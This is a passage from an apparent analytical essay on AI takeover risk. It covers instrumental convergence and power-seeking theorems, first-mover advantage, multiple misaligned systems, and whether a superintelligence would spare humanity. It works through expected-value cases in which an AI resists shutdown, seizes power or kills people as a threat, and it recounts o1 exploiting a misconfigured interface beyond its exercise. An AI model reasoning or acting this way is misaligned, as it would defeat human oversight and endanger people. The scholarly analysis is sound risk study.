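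He concludes that Turner and colleagues face a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then engineers could make an agent harmless by teaching it about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them equally. But then they would have to give up the assumption that each state counts separately, which made shutdown look unattractive in the first place.

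The best reply is the second option, which is to argue that some differences between states matter more than others. How a paperclip maximiser counts sheep has no bearing on its goal, so teaching it about Dreamland would give it no reason to go there. But the outside world contains many differences that might well matter to the goals of a system trained to do useful work. This reply seems correct to me, and it explains why nobody should expect Dreamland to work as a safety measure. However, the reply relies on information about which goals a system is likely to have, so the theorem cannot support a prediction made in complete ignorance of those goals. The same difficulty arose in counting goals, where the probability of a friendly goal depended on how we grouped the possibilities.

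His remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual values, not shuffled versions of them. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber. If he could also blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500), 18 of the 24 ways of shuffling the four values would make a crime his best option. This does not mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others. If they made each harmless set of values a thousand times as likely as each criminal one, his chance of being harmless would be about 99.7%, by the calculation used earlier for friendly goals.

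Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking "in the absence of prior information", but note that we do have prior information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner is less cautious in his doctoral thesis (2022), where he writes that, since most agent goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest that an agent "would very probably resist correction". A count of shuffled goals supports "very probably" only if the process that produces real agents is about as likely to give them one shuffle as another.

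The systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) that computational limits rule out instrumental convergence. He thinks a system whose intelligence was separate from its values would face the frame problem, because it would have to consider so many interacting variables that no physical computer could calculate a realistic utility function. He also points out that language models, unlike living things, have no intrinsic motivation to preserve themselves. His computational argument is a good reason to distrust theorems about perfectly optimal agents. But an agent does not need to calculate everything to notice that it will not finish a job if somebody turns it off, and instrumental convergence was meant to apply to agents with no intrinsic wish to survive.

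### Power as a larger set of available lotteries

Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, agrees that the existing theorems rest on narrow assumptions about goals and environments, but thinks the idea behind them is partly right. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he tries to state that idea more generally. In his model, agents make a series of choices, with chance events in between, until they reach one of a finite number of final outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, a probability for each outcome. Roughly, an agent is more powerful if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

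Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's final goals by supposing that it has a random utility function. The distribution must meet three conditions. Any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as probable as the same utilities shuffled among those outcomes. No region of possible utility functions has a probability of zero. And the agent is practically certain to prefer some outcomes to others, since an agent indifferent between all of them would have no goals. Tarsney assumes nothing else about the distribution. He also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and picks at random when two options tie.

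A kind of power is *weakly* convergent if a random agent, given two options, is at least as likely to choose the one with more of it as the one with less. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option with more, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions. Tarsney's first four propositions concern four senses in which one set of lotteries can be larger than another.

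| Proposition | The more powerful option offers | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusion | Every lottery that the other offers, and more | More likely to choose power, but not certain to |
| 2. Interiority | Every lottery that the other offers, with room to adjust it slightly in any direction | Chooses power with probability 1 |
| 3. Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of everything that the other offers, and more | At least as likely to choose power |
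| 4. Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of everything that the other offers, with room to adjust it in any direction | More likely to choose power, but not certain to |

For example, suppose one café serves only tea and another serves tea and coffee. An agent that prefers coffee goes to the second café, and one that prefers tea picks a café at random. If the two preferences are equally likely, the agent chooses the second café 75% of the time. This is power in the sense of Proposition 1. Proposition 2 is stronger because an agent with any preference between outcomes can always gain by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

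The relabelled versions of power let us compare options that lead to different outcomes, but the results are weaker. Tarsney describes a choice between going up and going down. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in one and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the other. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery available by going up becomes one of the two available by going down, so going down gives the agent more power in the sense of Proposition 3. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. These preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

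A random agent leans towards power if there is room for adjustment in every direction (Proposition 4), but it can still prefer a less powerful option. For example, one option might fix the probability of outcome 1 at 80% and each of the others at 10%, while a more powerful option gave outcome 2 about 80% and let the agent adjust the odds a little. An agent that strongly preferred outcome 1 would choose the less powerful option.

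According to Tarsney, Gallow warned that some definitions make the usefulness of power a tautology, which would leave the thesis true but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also show something about how much an agent would sacrifice for power. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.6 and a more powerful one at 0.7, but trying to reach the more powerful one risks an outcome worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile as long as that risk is below 1/7, or about 14%.

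Tarsney adds that several familiar instrumental goals are special cases of power. Free information never reduces the set of available lotteries, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't. General-purpose resources, such as money or energy, may extend the set in every direction. Survival counts too, if we assume a living agent could produce the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. He admits that these claims are somewhat idealised, especially the one about resources. Real choices usually involve trade-offs, in which each option rules out something that another allows.

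### Why power has no complete ranking

According to Tarsney's Proposition 5, no measure can both rank every pair of options by how much power they give an agent and predict which option a random agent is likely to choose. An example with three outcomes is enough to show why.

Option A lets the agent remove one of three outcomes and leaves the other two equally likely. Option B lets it give one outcome a probability of 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. Two different agents might face this choice, one that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other two, and one that likes only one outcome.

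| Values of the three outcomes | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 (one bad outcome) | 1 | 4/5 | A |
| 1, 0, 0 (one good outcome) | 1/2 | 3/5 | B |

The agent in the first row uses A to rule out the bad outcome, while the agent in the second row uses B to make the good outcome as likely as it can. Neither option gives more power to both agents, because each needs a different kind of power. Tarsney calls the two agents "easy to please" and "hard to please".

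There are also agents in between. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*. Option A is then worth (1 + *m*)/2 and option B is worth 3/5 + *m*/5, so A is better when *m* is above 1/3. If the three values, before rescaling, are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, *m* is above 1/3 two thirds of the time and a random agent probably chooses A. But a distribution that nearly always puts *m* close to 0 can also satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions, and an agent drawn from it probably chooses B. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals doesn't know which distribution is right.

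Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence may not be very informative about agents in a world like ours, where pursuing power is risky and requires giving up other things. He expects it to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. He also notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any toppings another suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

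Tarsney's main reply to sceptics is that we should not be extremely confident a system is harmless if most kinds of goals would lead it to seek power and we cannot check its goals before deploying it. He remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about". This is a reasonable argument against complacency, but it does not show that the probability is 50%. Tarsney does not claim that developers will produce agents with random goals, and he leaves open whether aligning them will be hard.

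### Gallow's biases and a reply

Gallow considered a similar question in "Instrumental Divergence" (*Philosophical Studies*). As Clark summarises it, Gallow found that an agent with randomly selected desires would be biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that give it more choices later, but that none of its biases would guarantee a particular choice. He did not find a bias towards self-preservation, and wrote that we should not give "better than even odds" to the agent promoting its own survival. Tarsney's assumption about the living agent that does nothing is therefore important, because a random agent might care whether it was alive or dead, and the two outcomes would then differ even if everything else in the world was the same.

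Clark responds by starting with an agent that has a definite goal, instead of averaging over random desires. If the goal takes time to achieve and people might cancel it along the way, the agent can expect to achieve less. For example, if an agent would achieve 100 units of its goal without interference, but there is a 10% chance that interference reduces this by 80, it can expect 92 units. It could expect 8 more if it removed the threat without losing any units in the process. This holds whether the units are paperclips or theorems, so it does not depend on how common any goal is.

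The conclusion applies only if the agent regards its goal as settled and the goal does not depend on the welfare of the people who could shut the agent down. The agent must also think that people might shut it down even when it is right about the goal and pursuing it well. An agent that is unsure what it should be doing may prefer to leave people in charge, since it could learn from their interference.

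Clark also does not claim that the agent would attack anyone. It might instead comply, make itself indispensable or influence its overseers, depending on the downsides of each. He concedes this point to Gallow, because "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". So his answer avoids the problem of choosing a distribution, but it gets us only part of the way from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit.

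### What we can predict without knowing the goals

Suppose that an agent can expect a value of *V* if it carries on with its work in the ordinary way. If it tries to seize power, it succeeds with probability *p* and gets *W*, or fails and gets *F*. Let *H* be the weight the agent itself gives to the harm that the attempt does to people. The agent makes the attempt if

*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *H* > *V*.

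If we don't know an agent's goals, we can say little more than that *W* is probably at least as large as *V*, since an agent with more power could usually still do whatever it would have done without it. We should still expect many agents to accept extra options, information and resources when they lose nothing by doing so, and to count shutdown as a loss if they have something left to do.

We cannot infer anything about the size of *H*, which would include Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank, or about how much larger *W* is than *V*. For the agent that could expect 92 units of its goal, or 100 if nobody could interfere, *V* is 92 and *W* is 100. If a failed attempt leaves it with nothing and it does not mind the harm, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 92%. Under the same assumptions, a paperclip maximiser that could make a billion paperclips through ordinary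 work, or 10³⁰ by controlling the universe, should take any chance of success better than 1 in 10²¹. Bostrom's claim that an agent would seek resources without limit is convincing for goals of this kind, but many possible goals are not like this.

An agent that wants at least one million paperclips, and is already 99.9999% sure it has made them, would gain almost nothing from more power. It would risk losing them in an attempt to take over only if it were even more certain of succeeding. Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion about this agent because he assumed it had nothing to lose by continuing. A modest goal may therefore restrain an agent that could be defeated, but it gives people very little protection from one that is sure to win.

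## First-mover advantage and why one system could decide the outcome

The first-mover thesis describes an agent that is sure to win. Powerful people with bad aims usually run into others who can stop them, so the outcome depends on many people's goals and relative power. If one system gained a decisive strategic advantage, the outcome would depend on that system's goals alone. Bostrom compares humanity's position in that case to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

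The thesis also implies that people could not correct a mistake. Bostrom expects humanity to get only one attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would prevent people from replacing it or changing its goals. Suppose value-loading fails in 30% of attempts. If people notice and repair nine failures out of ten, 3% of attempts leave a powerful system with the wrong goals, but if the system can block every repair, the figure is 30%.

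The premise helps explain why some people see the future as all-or-nothing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a common view on which we either fail to align AI and lose control permanently, or succeed and use AI to solve all our other problems. The essay rejects this view, partly because AI that could replace human researchers might compress decades of technological change into years or months and create many other challenges. The view is more plausible if a single system will end up in charge, because many more outcomes are possible if power stays divided among systems with good, bad and middling goals.

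### Why the leader might get that far ahead

Bostrom bases the thesis mainly on timing. If one project reaches strong superintelligence some months before the next, its system may have time to stop the others and form a singleton. It might do so with what he calls "superpowers", skills at which it substantially outperforms the rest of civilisation combined. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary written for an online reading group on the book, lists six that a system might have: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A system with one superpower could use it to acquire others. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might be less averse to risk than a government, and so more willing to use its lead.

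The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that much greater intelligence would bring correspondingly greater power. He argued that brains grew far more during the long evolution before humans than in the last step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no such increase in power. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. This comparison seems too weak for a system that, by Bostrom's definition, would far outdo the best human strategists and programmers. But outdoing each of them separately is easier than outdoing all of them together, so a superintelligence need not have any superpowers in Bostrom's sense.

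In a reading group discussion of decisive strategic advantage led by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a budget of a billion dollars. Even if the team became 10,000 times as productive, it would account for only a modest fraction of world output, and at 1,000 times it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought other people were more likely to confiscate a dominant AI firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal everyone else's. But if AI research suddenly and unexpectedly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. Without a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

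Another participant cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others pointed out that epidemics and many local rebels had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow ending up in charge. If he is right, Christiano's comparison of budgets is incomplete, because a system could direct resources it did not own.

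### Why absolute power attracts nearly every agent

The first-mover thesis also affects how much we can predict from instrumental convergence. Tarsney defines *absolute power* as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No position is better than this for an expected utility maximiser, whatever its goals. An agent with absolute power can choose the best outcome, and no gamble has a higher expected value than that, because a gamble's expected value is an average of the values of its possible outcomes.

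In the earlier example, option A let an agent rule out one of three outcomes, and option B let it make one outcome more likely than the others. The two agents disagreed about which was better. A third option, C, would let an agent choose any of the three outcomes with certainty. The agent that likes only one outcome values C at 1, compared with 1/2 for A and 3/5 for B. The agent that dislikes only one outcome values both A and C at 1. So neither agent prefers any other option to C.

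The result doesn't require absolute power in this strict sense, which nobody will ever have. If the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst is worth 0, and an agent can bring about whatever it chooses with 99% reliability, its position is worth at least 0.99. Tarsney concludes that most expected utility maximisers would be tempted to seek nearly absolute power, unless they could already expect something very good without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it.

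This is why he expects instrumental convergence to predict less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power. Suppose an agent's ordinary prospects are worth 0.5, absolute power is worth 1, a failed attempt is worth 0, and the agent gives no weight to the harm it would do. It should try to take over if its chance of success is above 50%. If that chance is 5% against several strong rivals and 95% with a decisive strategic advantage, the same goals would lead it to attempt a takeover only in the second case.

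Each premise therefore makes the other more likely, so it is a mistake to estimate their probabilities separately and multiply them. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 30% chance of being able to take over, and that it has an 80% chance of trying if it is able to and a 20% chance if it isn't. Its overall chance of trying is then 38%. Multiplying 38% by 30% gives about 11%, but the chance that it both tries and is able to succeed is 24% (0.3 × 0.8).

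A first mover can also lose its lead if it doesn't defend it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. An agent that wanted resources and saw rivals as threats would have reason to use its lead to stop them.

This dependence can also weaken Bostrom's argument, because somebody who rejects the first-mover thesis should also expect less power-seeking, which falls from 80% to 20% in the example. Tarsney's result leaves out agents that object to seizing power in itself. He remarks that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. But developers have an obvious reason to train the aversion into their systems, and whether they can is a question about value-loading.

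### Several systems instead of one

Suppose that no system gets far ahead, and five superintelligences come into use at about the same time. Each has a 30% chance of being misaligned badly enough to want to take over, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them is misaligned in this way is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83.

With a single system the chance would have been 0.3, so dividing power among five systems makes it much more likely that at least one powerful system has dangerous goals. It also makes such a system less likely to be able to act on them, since the other four and the people they work for may be able to stop it. Which effect matters more depends on how many misaligned systems it would take to cause a catastrophe.

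| Misaligned systems needed for a catastrophe | Chance if independent | Chance with a possible shared flaw | Chance if all five are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 83% | 65% | 30% |
| At least 2 | 47% | 33% | 30% |
| At least 3 | 16% | 22% | 30% |
| At least 4 | 3% | 19% | 30% |
| All 5 | 0.2% | 12% | 30% |

Independence is unlikely, because developers use similar training methods, read the same research and hire from one another. In the third column, there is a 20% chance that all five developers use methods that share a flaw. Each system has a 90% chance of being misaligned if they do and a 15% chance if they don't. The overall chance for each system is still 30%, as in the second column. In the last column, the systems are so similar that either all are misaligned or none is.

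A shared flaw lowers the risk of catastrophe if one misaligned system is enough to cause it, because the failures are concentrated in fewer possible worlds. But it greatly raises the risk if the other systems are supposed to keep a bad one in check, because the chance that all five are misaligned is nearly fifty times as high in the third column as in the second.

Independence could also fail over time. If the first misaligned system did something alarming but limited, other developers could look for the same flaw and fix it. A more patient system might instead sabotage its rivals' training or persuade some of them to cooperate with it. The table also counts only how many systems are misaligned, which is a poor guide to who would side with whom. Five misaligned systems might obstruct one another because they want incompatible things, and even perfectly aligned systems would have little reason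 to defend humanity together if they belonged to governments at war.

### Catastrophe without world domination

Kaj Sotala suggests in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2019) that it may be unwise to concentrate only on cases where an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. He introduces a weaker condition, the *major strategic advantage*, which *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) defines as a lead in technology and other respects large enough to put human society at risk of catastrophe. For example, an AI might act too early, fail to take over, and kill hundreds of millions of people in the attempt.

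The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, and may require being safe from any present or future attack. Several countries have enough nuclear weapons to cause a global disaster, but none of them rules the world. An AI system could cause human extinction by releasing a deadly enough pathogen, even if the power grid then collapsed and the system was destroyed too.

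Sotala's condition, a major strategic advantage rather than a decisive one, is easier for an AI to meet, but the resulting catastrophe might not be existential in Bostrom's sense. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people. Anyone who relies on Sotala's condition therefore needs a further reason to think that the damage would be permanent.

Rivalry could also make a system act sooner. Sotala points out that an AI might turn against its makers without wanting to rule the world, for instance to gain more autonomy and to defeat takeover attempts by more powerful AIs. This complicates Tarsney's expectation about a world with many powers, because rivals lower an agent's chance of success but can lower the value of staying peaceful even more. Suppose the agent whose ordinary prospects are worth 0.5 believes there is a 95% chance that a stronger rival will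 soon leave it with nothing. Waiting is then worth only 0.025, so even a 5% chance of absolute power is worth trying for.

People might also lose control without any system attacking them. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a scenario in which AI systems make up a growing share of the economy, which strengthens the incentive to develop more of them and hand over control. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that waits for human approval, and the same might be true of armies. Each could reverse its choice at first, but it would then fall behind competitors that kept letting AI decide. After enough of these choices, people might own very little that they could run without AI. Sotala adds that an AI that had slowly accumulated power might later find a way to increase it sharply.

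Bostrom also devotes chapter 11 of his book to outcomes with many powerful systems, where he compares human workers to the horses that machines replaced. He considers whether a singleton might form later, perhaps by treaty. If the systems agreed on rules and could enforce them, their agreement would be a singleton under his definition, and people might not be a party to it.

Humans could lose control even if the first-mover thesis is false, but the argument would then need separate premises about competition, what the systems would agree to, and why people would keep handing over control after they saw where it led. People would also probably have more time to notice a mistake and more than one chance to correct it.

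### How large current leads are

Today's AI systems are not superintelligent, but the gaps between them are some evidence of how easily one developer can pull away from the others. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In a 2026 analysis, it found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen other models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 held it the longest of these, at 98 days.

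These figures make leads look somewhat shorter than they are. Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. It also counts models rather than companies. The model that o1 replaced, o1-mini, also came from OpenAI, so the company was ahead for 194 days in a row.

By other measures, the followers are several months behind. Between January and May 2026, the best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Under a stricter test of when an open model has caught up, the gap was six months. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had been an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

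The true gap between open and closed models may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise more for the public ones. Leading companies also do not always release their best systems. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

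Gaps of a few months are evidence against one developer already being far ahead, but the same gap could be a much larger lead during rapid self-improvement. Suppose that AI research speeds up tenfold once a system is good enough to do it, and that the leader gets there four months before the next developer. In those four months, the leader makes as much progress as it previously would have in 40. When the follower gets the same speed-up, it is still four months behind on the calendar, but the leader is ahead by 40 months of progress at the old pace. If the speed-up were only 50%, the leader would be ahead by six months.

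A milder change of this kind has already happened. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, so a month's lead has since been worth nearly twice as many points. Scott Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, thinks the move to superintelligence could take about a year and depend on better software alone, in which case open models would be too far behind to act as a check on the leader.

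The calculation assumes that the follower doesn't benefit from the leader's progress. But the follower might buy access to the leader's systems, steal them or copy their methods. Grace observed that until a system produces most of its own improvement, most of that improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. Leads have been short partly because ideas spread quickly between companies. A company could slow that spread if it stopped publishing and kept its best system for internal use, and outsiders would then find its lead hard to measure.

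Even a very long lead over other developers would give the system itself only part of a decisive strategic advantage. Its makers could restrain it without catching up with it, because they start out in control of its computers, training and access to the outside world. If they kept that control, they would have the advantage, and the future would depend on their goals instead of the system's.

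## Whether seeking power leads to existential catastrophe

Tarsney describes three ways a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control and takes power could cause a catastrophe. The system might achieve its final goal by using up the matter and energy that people need. It might kill or enslave people so that they can never threaten its position. Or it might let them live, and their loss of control over the future might itself be the catastrophe. Bostrom's outline relies mostly on the system's need for resources and ends with human extinction.

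### The cost of sparing the Earth

Some people expect a superintelligence to leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system offers so much more. The Earth is certainly a small part of what an expanding system could collect. If *r* is the Earth's radius (about 6,400 km) and *d* is its distance from the Sun (about 150 million km), the share of the Sun's output that reaches it is

π*r*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

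or about one part in 2.2 billion. A system that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2024 that a superintelligence would not have a reason to spare us just because it would lose little by doing so. He compared it with asking Bernard Arnault, who then had about $170 billion, for $77. That is about one part in 2.2 billion of his wealth, the same as the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he would not send a stranger $77 for that reason alone. Likewise, a system that wanted only to get as much energy as possible would take Earth's sunlight too, because even that small fraction would add to its total.

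Critics replied that Arnault gives large sums to charity. He does, but to causes he has chosen, so the reply supports Yudkowsky's narrow point that giving depends on motive rather than price. Yudkowsky's argument also applies only to a system that is indifferent to people, and he needs other arguments to show that the first superintelligence would be indifferent.

Sparing the Earth would sometimes require a superintelligence to give up more than one part in 2.2 billion of the resources available to it. A new superintelligence would start out on the Earth, where nearly everything it could reach is also within our reach, and going elsewhere for materials would delay it. *On eating the sun* points out that the Sun also contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which a system could use to build and run computers. The Earth's mass is about 1/333,000 of the Sun's. If the system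 took the Sun apart, leaving a gap in its solar collectors would not preserve our sunlight, and people would need another source of light and heat.

Keeping people alive without the Earth could take even less energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food and running their habitats would take more, but the total would still be tiny for a system with access to a whole star.

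### Whether slight concern would be enough

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a superintelligence would spare people if it liked having them around more than it liked anything else it could make from the same matter. He compares this to horses, which survived after cars and tractors replaced most working horses because some people like having them around. He thinks that getting a system to care about people in this way is a large part of the alignment problem, and that nobody knows how to do it.

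Paul Christiano answered that a tiny amount of concern might be enough, and that it might arise without anyone intending it. Humans are our only example of highly intelligent minds. They evolved without anyone planning for them to be kind, but Christiano thinks they would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want. He also thinks that a system with many different goals has many chances to include some concern for the weak. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

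A system that used a millionth of the Sun's output to support people could give them as much sunlight as about 2,200 Earths receive. If it used only a trillionth, it could not keep the whole planet warm, but each of eight billion people would have about 48 kilowatts, nearly 500 times the power a human body uses.

With so much energy available, how much a system cares matters less than what it cares about. Soares replied that there are many ways to care about what weak creatures want, and that most of them would not give us a good future. A system might grant people's wishes exactly as expressed, including the ruinous ones. It might also change people to want things that are easier to supply, or use its trillionth of the resources to make something humanlike that it preferred to humans. Soares doubts that humans have the simple kind of concern Christiano describes. He expects that if we met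 a young alien species, we would try to teach it about friendship instead of just giving it what it wanted.

Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore assume that the system has no concern for people, or that any concern it has would not keep existing people alive and well. Christiano must assume that it cares about the people who exist and what they would want for themselves. Human behaviour gives him some support, but people kill billions of farm animals a year despite caring about animals to some degree. He accepts that people kill cows when doing so helps them get something else they want. Slight concern would protect us only if it did not conflict with anything the system wanted more.

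*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, takes the middle position that misaligned AI would kill a large fraction of people but probably not everyone. It warns that the topic is very speculative. It also claims that raising the probability of extinction after a takeover from 10% to 90% should not much change what people do now. That is reasonable if the main loss is control of the future, which people would lose in either case, but it is less convincing to somebody who mainly wants to know whether their children would survive.

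### Trade and retaliation

People might survive by being useful to a superintelligence. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, because each can concentrate on the goods it gives up least to produce. Yudkowsky objects that the principle compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other side's land.

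Suppose people could use the Earth's sunlight to produce goods worth 1 unit a year to the system, and the system could produce 1,000 units with the same sunlight. If people stay, the system gains up to 1 unit a year by trading with them, but if it can remove them without losing anything, it gains 1,000 by using the sunlight itself. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many horses' work was no longer worth the price of their hay.

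However, the system might lose resources by taking the sunlight. Bales (2024) notes in *AI takeover and human disempowerment* that even the winner of a war can suffer heavy losses, and that people would fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled. They might also find allies among the attacker's rivals. In the example, the system does better by trading if it would lose more than 999 units a year by fighting.

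Bales also imagines that humanity has extremely destructive weapons that could survive a first attack. Even a purely selfish system might then leave us the Earth, because the Earth would be worth so little to it. If the system could have the rest of the Sun's output in peace, it should not accept more than a one in 2.2 billion chance of losing all of that to gain the Earth's share.

But trade and weapons protect people only while the system might lose or suffer serious damage. A system with a decisive strategic advantage might be able to disable the weapons before anybody could use them.

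A more speculative suggestion is that the system would preserve us in case it later met other superintelligences. They might trust it more if it had treated its makers well, or offer it something in exchange for us. Soares considers a version of this and points out that the system could kill everyone and keep scans of their brains to sell.

### People as a threat

A system might also kill people to stop them from interfering. Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that the new one might endanger the first. This gives the system a reason to act against people even if it has no use for their atoms.

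The possibility that people could build a rival is not necessarily a reason for an AI system to kill them. Bales suggests that the system might need to do little more than governments already do when they limit access to some dangerous technologies. People without advanced computers or the factories that make them could not build a rival, and they might otherwise live much as they do now.

Suppose that the system has already taken away these technologies. Let *a* be the chance that trying to kill everyone would go wrong and cost the system everything, *b* the chance that leaving them alive would eventually do so, and *c* the share of its resources that sparing them uses up. If the system cares only about its resources, it kills them when

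*b* + *c* > *a*,

as long as all three numbers are small. If *a* is one in a million, *b* is one in ten million and *c* is one in 2.2 billion, it leaves them alone. If *b* is one in a thousand, it kills them. The cost of sparing the Earth hardly affects either decision. But if the system is certain that killing them would succeed, *a* is zero and it kills them even if they are harmless, because *c* is still more than zero.

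Bales concludes that AI systems would have reason to control people only if their abilities fell within a "Goldilocks zone", strong enough to overpower us but weak enough to benefit from our work or be threatened by our resistance. If abilities grow gradually, systems might pass through this zone, oppress people for a time and then no longer have reason to control them. But people would still be in danger from a system that wanted all the resources it could get, because it would still have a use for the Earth.

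### Goals that are easier to satisfy

Extinction is much less likely if the system's goal does not always give it a reason to acquire more resources. Bales calls goals that apply over long periods and large scales "broadly scoped". A stock-trading system has a broadly scoped goal if it is designed to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, and a narrowly scoped goal if it is designed only to give good advice on a particular trade within the next minute. Capturing the Sun's energy would not help with the narrow goal. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether future systems will have broadly scoped goals.

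For its goal to be narrow in his sense, a system must want a limited amount and also ignore tiny improvements in its chance of success. Bostrom's agent with a target of one million paperclips does not meet the second condition, because it keeps working to become slightly more certain that it has reached the target. It might see people as a threat for the same reason.

Many goals lie between these extremes, with each extra unit of resources worth less than the one before. Suppose a system with *R* thousandths of the Sun's output achieves *R*/(*R* + 1) of its goal. The first thousandth achieves half the goal. If the system controls the entire output and gives up the Earth's share, it loses about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ of its goal, a thousandth of what a system that valued every unit equally would lose.

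This makes slight concern for people much more likely to save them, but it does not give a system that concern. A completely indifferent system would still take the Earth, even though it would gain almost nothing. A system with no motive to spare people would leave them alone only if more resources had become worthless to it.

A system might also be averse to certain acts. Bales mentions that rewards during training might teach systems to refuse some means of achieving their goals, as many people refuse to kill an innocent person even for some greater good. A system that refused to kill would not turn people into paperclips, however many paperclips it could make. But the aversion would have to cover side effects, since a system could kill everyone by blocking out the Sun without attacking anybody. It would also have to cover harms other than death, because a system could lock people up for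 ever without breaking a rule against killing.

Yudkowsky doubts that goals or habits of this kind would keep us safe. If a company built an AI that went to live in the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, he expects the company would call it a failure and build another. If many developers build superintelligences, a single ambitious system could use up the sunlight even if the others were modest.

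He also argues that training systems to solve harder problems makes them more persistent. His example is o1, a language model that OpenAI tested in 2024 on a computer security exercise. The server it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control interface, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the secret text the model was looking for. Finding this unexpected solution is good evidence of persistence. But persistence differs from wanting more and more, and this task ended once the model had the text.

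Yudkowsky's technical reasons are more relevant to whether a system's goals have a limit. If training produces a hundred different goals, he thinks at least one of them will probably be unlimited, and one unlimited goal may be enough to make every extra bit of energy worth having. He also argues that a system which only looks for a good enough plan might still build a second system that maximises, because doing so could itself be a good enough plan.

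The strength of that last argument depends on where the limit is. If the system would accept any adequate plan, its goals give it no reason not to build a maximiser. But if it values people's safety, or objects to causing their deaths, it would have reason not to build a successor that lacked these values. Defenders of instrumental convergence would find this hard to deny, since they argue that agents usually try to preserve their final goals. They can still doubt that training would produce the right aversion, or that the aversion would cover the unfamiliar options open to a superintelligence.

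The effects of many systems with modest goals might also add up. Bales compares such systems to a plague of locusts, which can strip a field although each insect eats very little.

### Losing control without extinction

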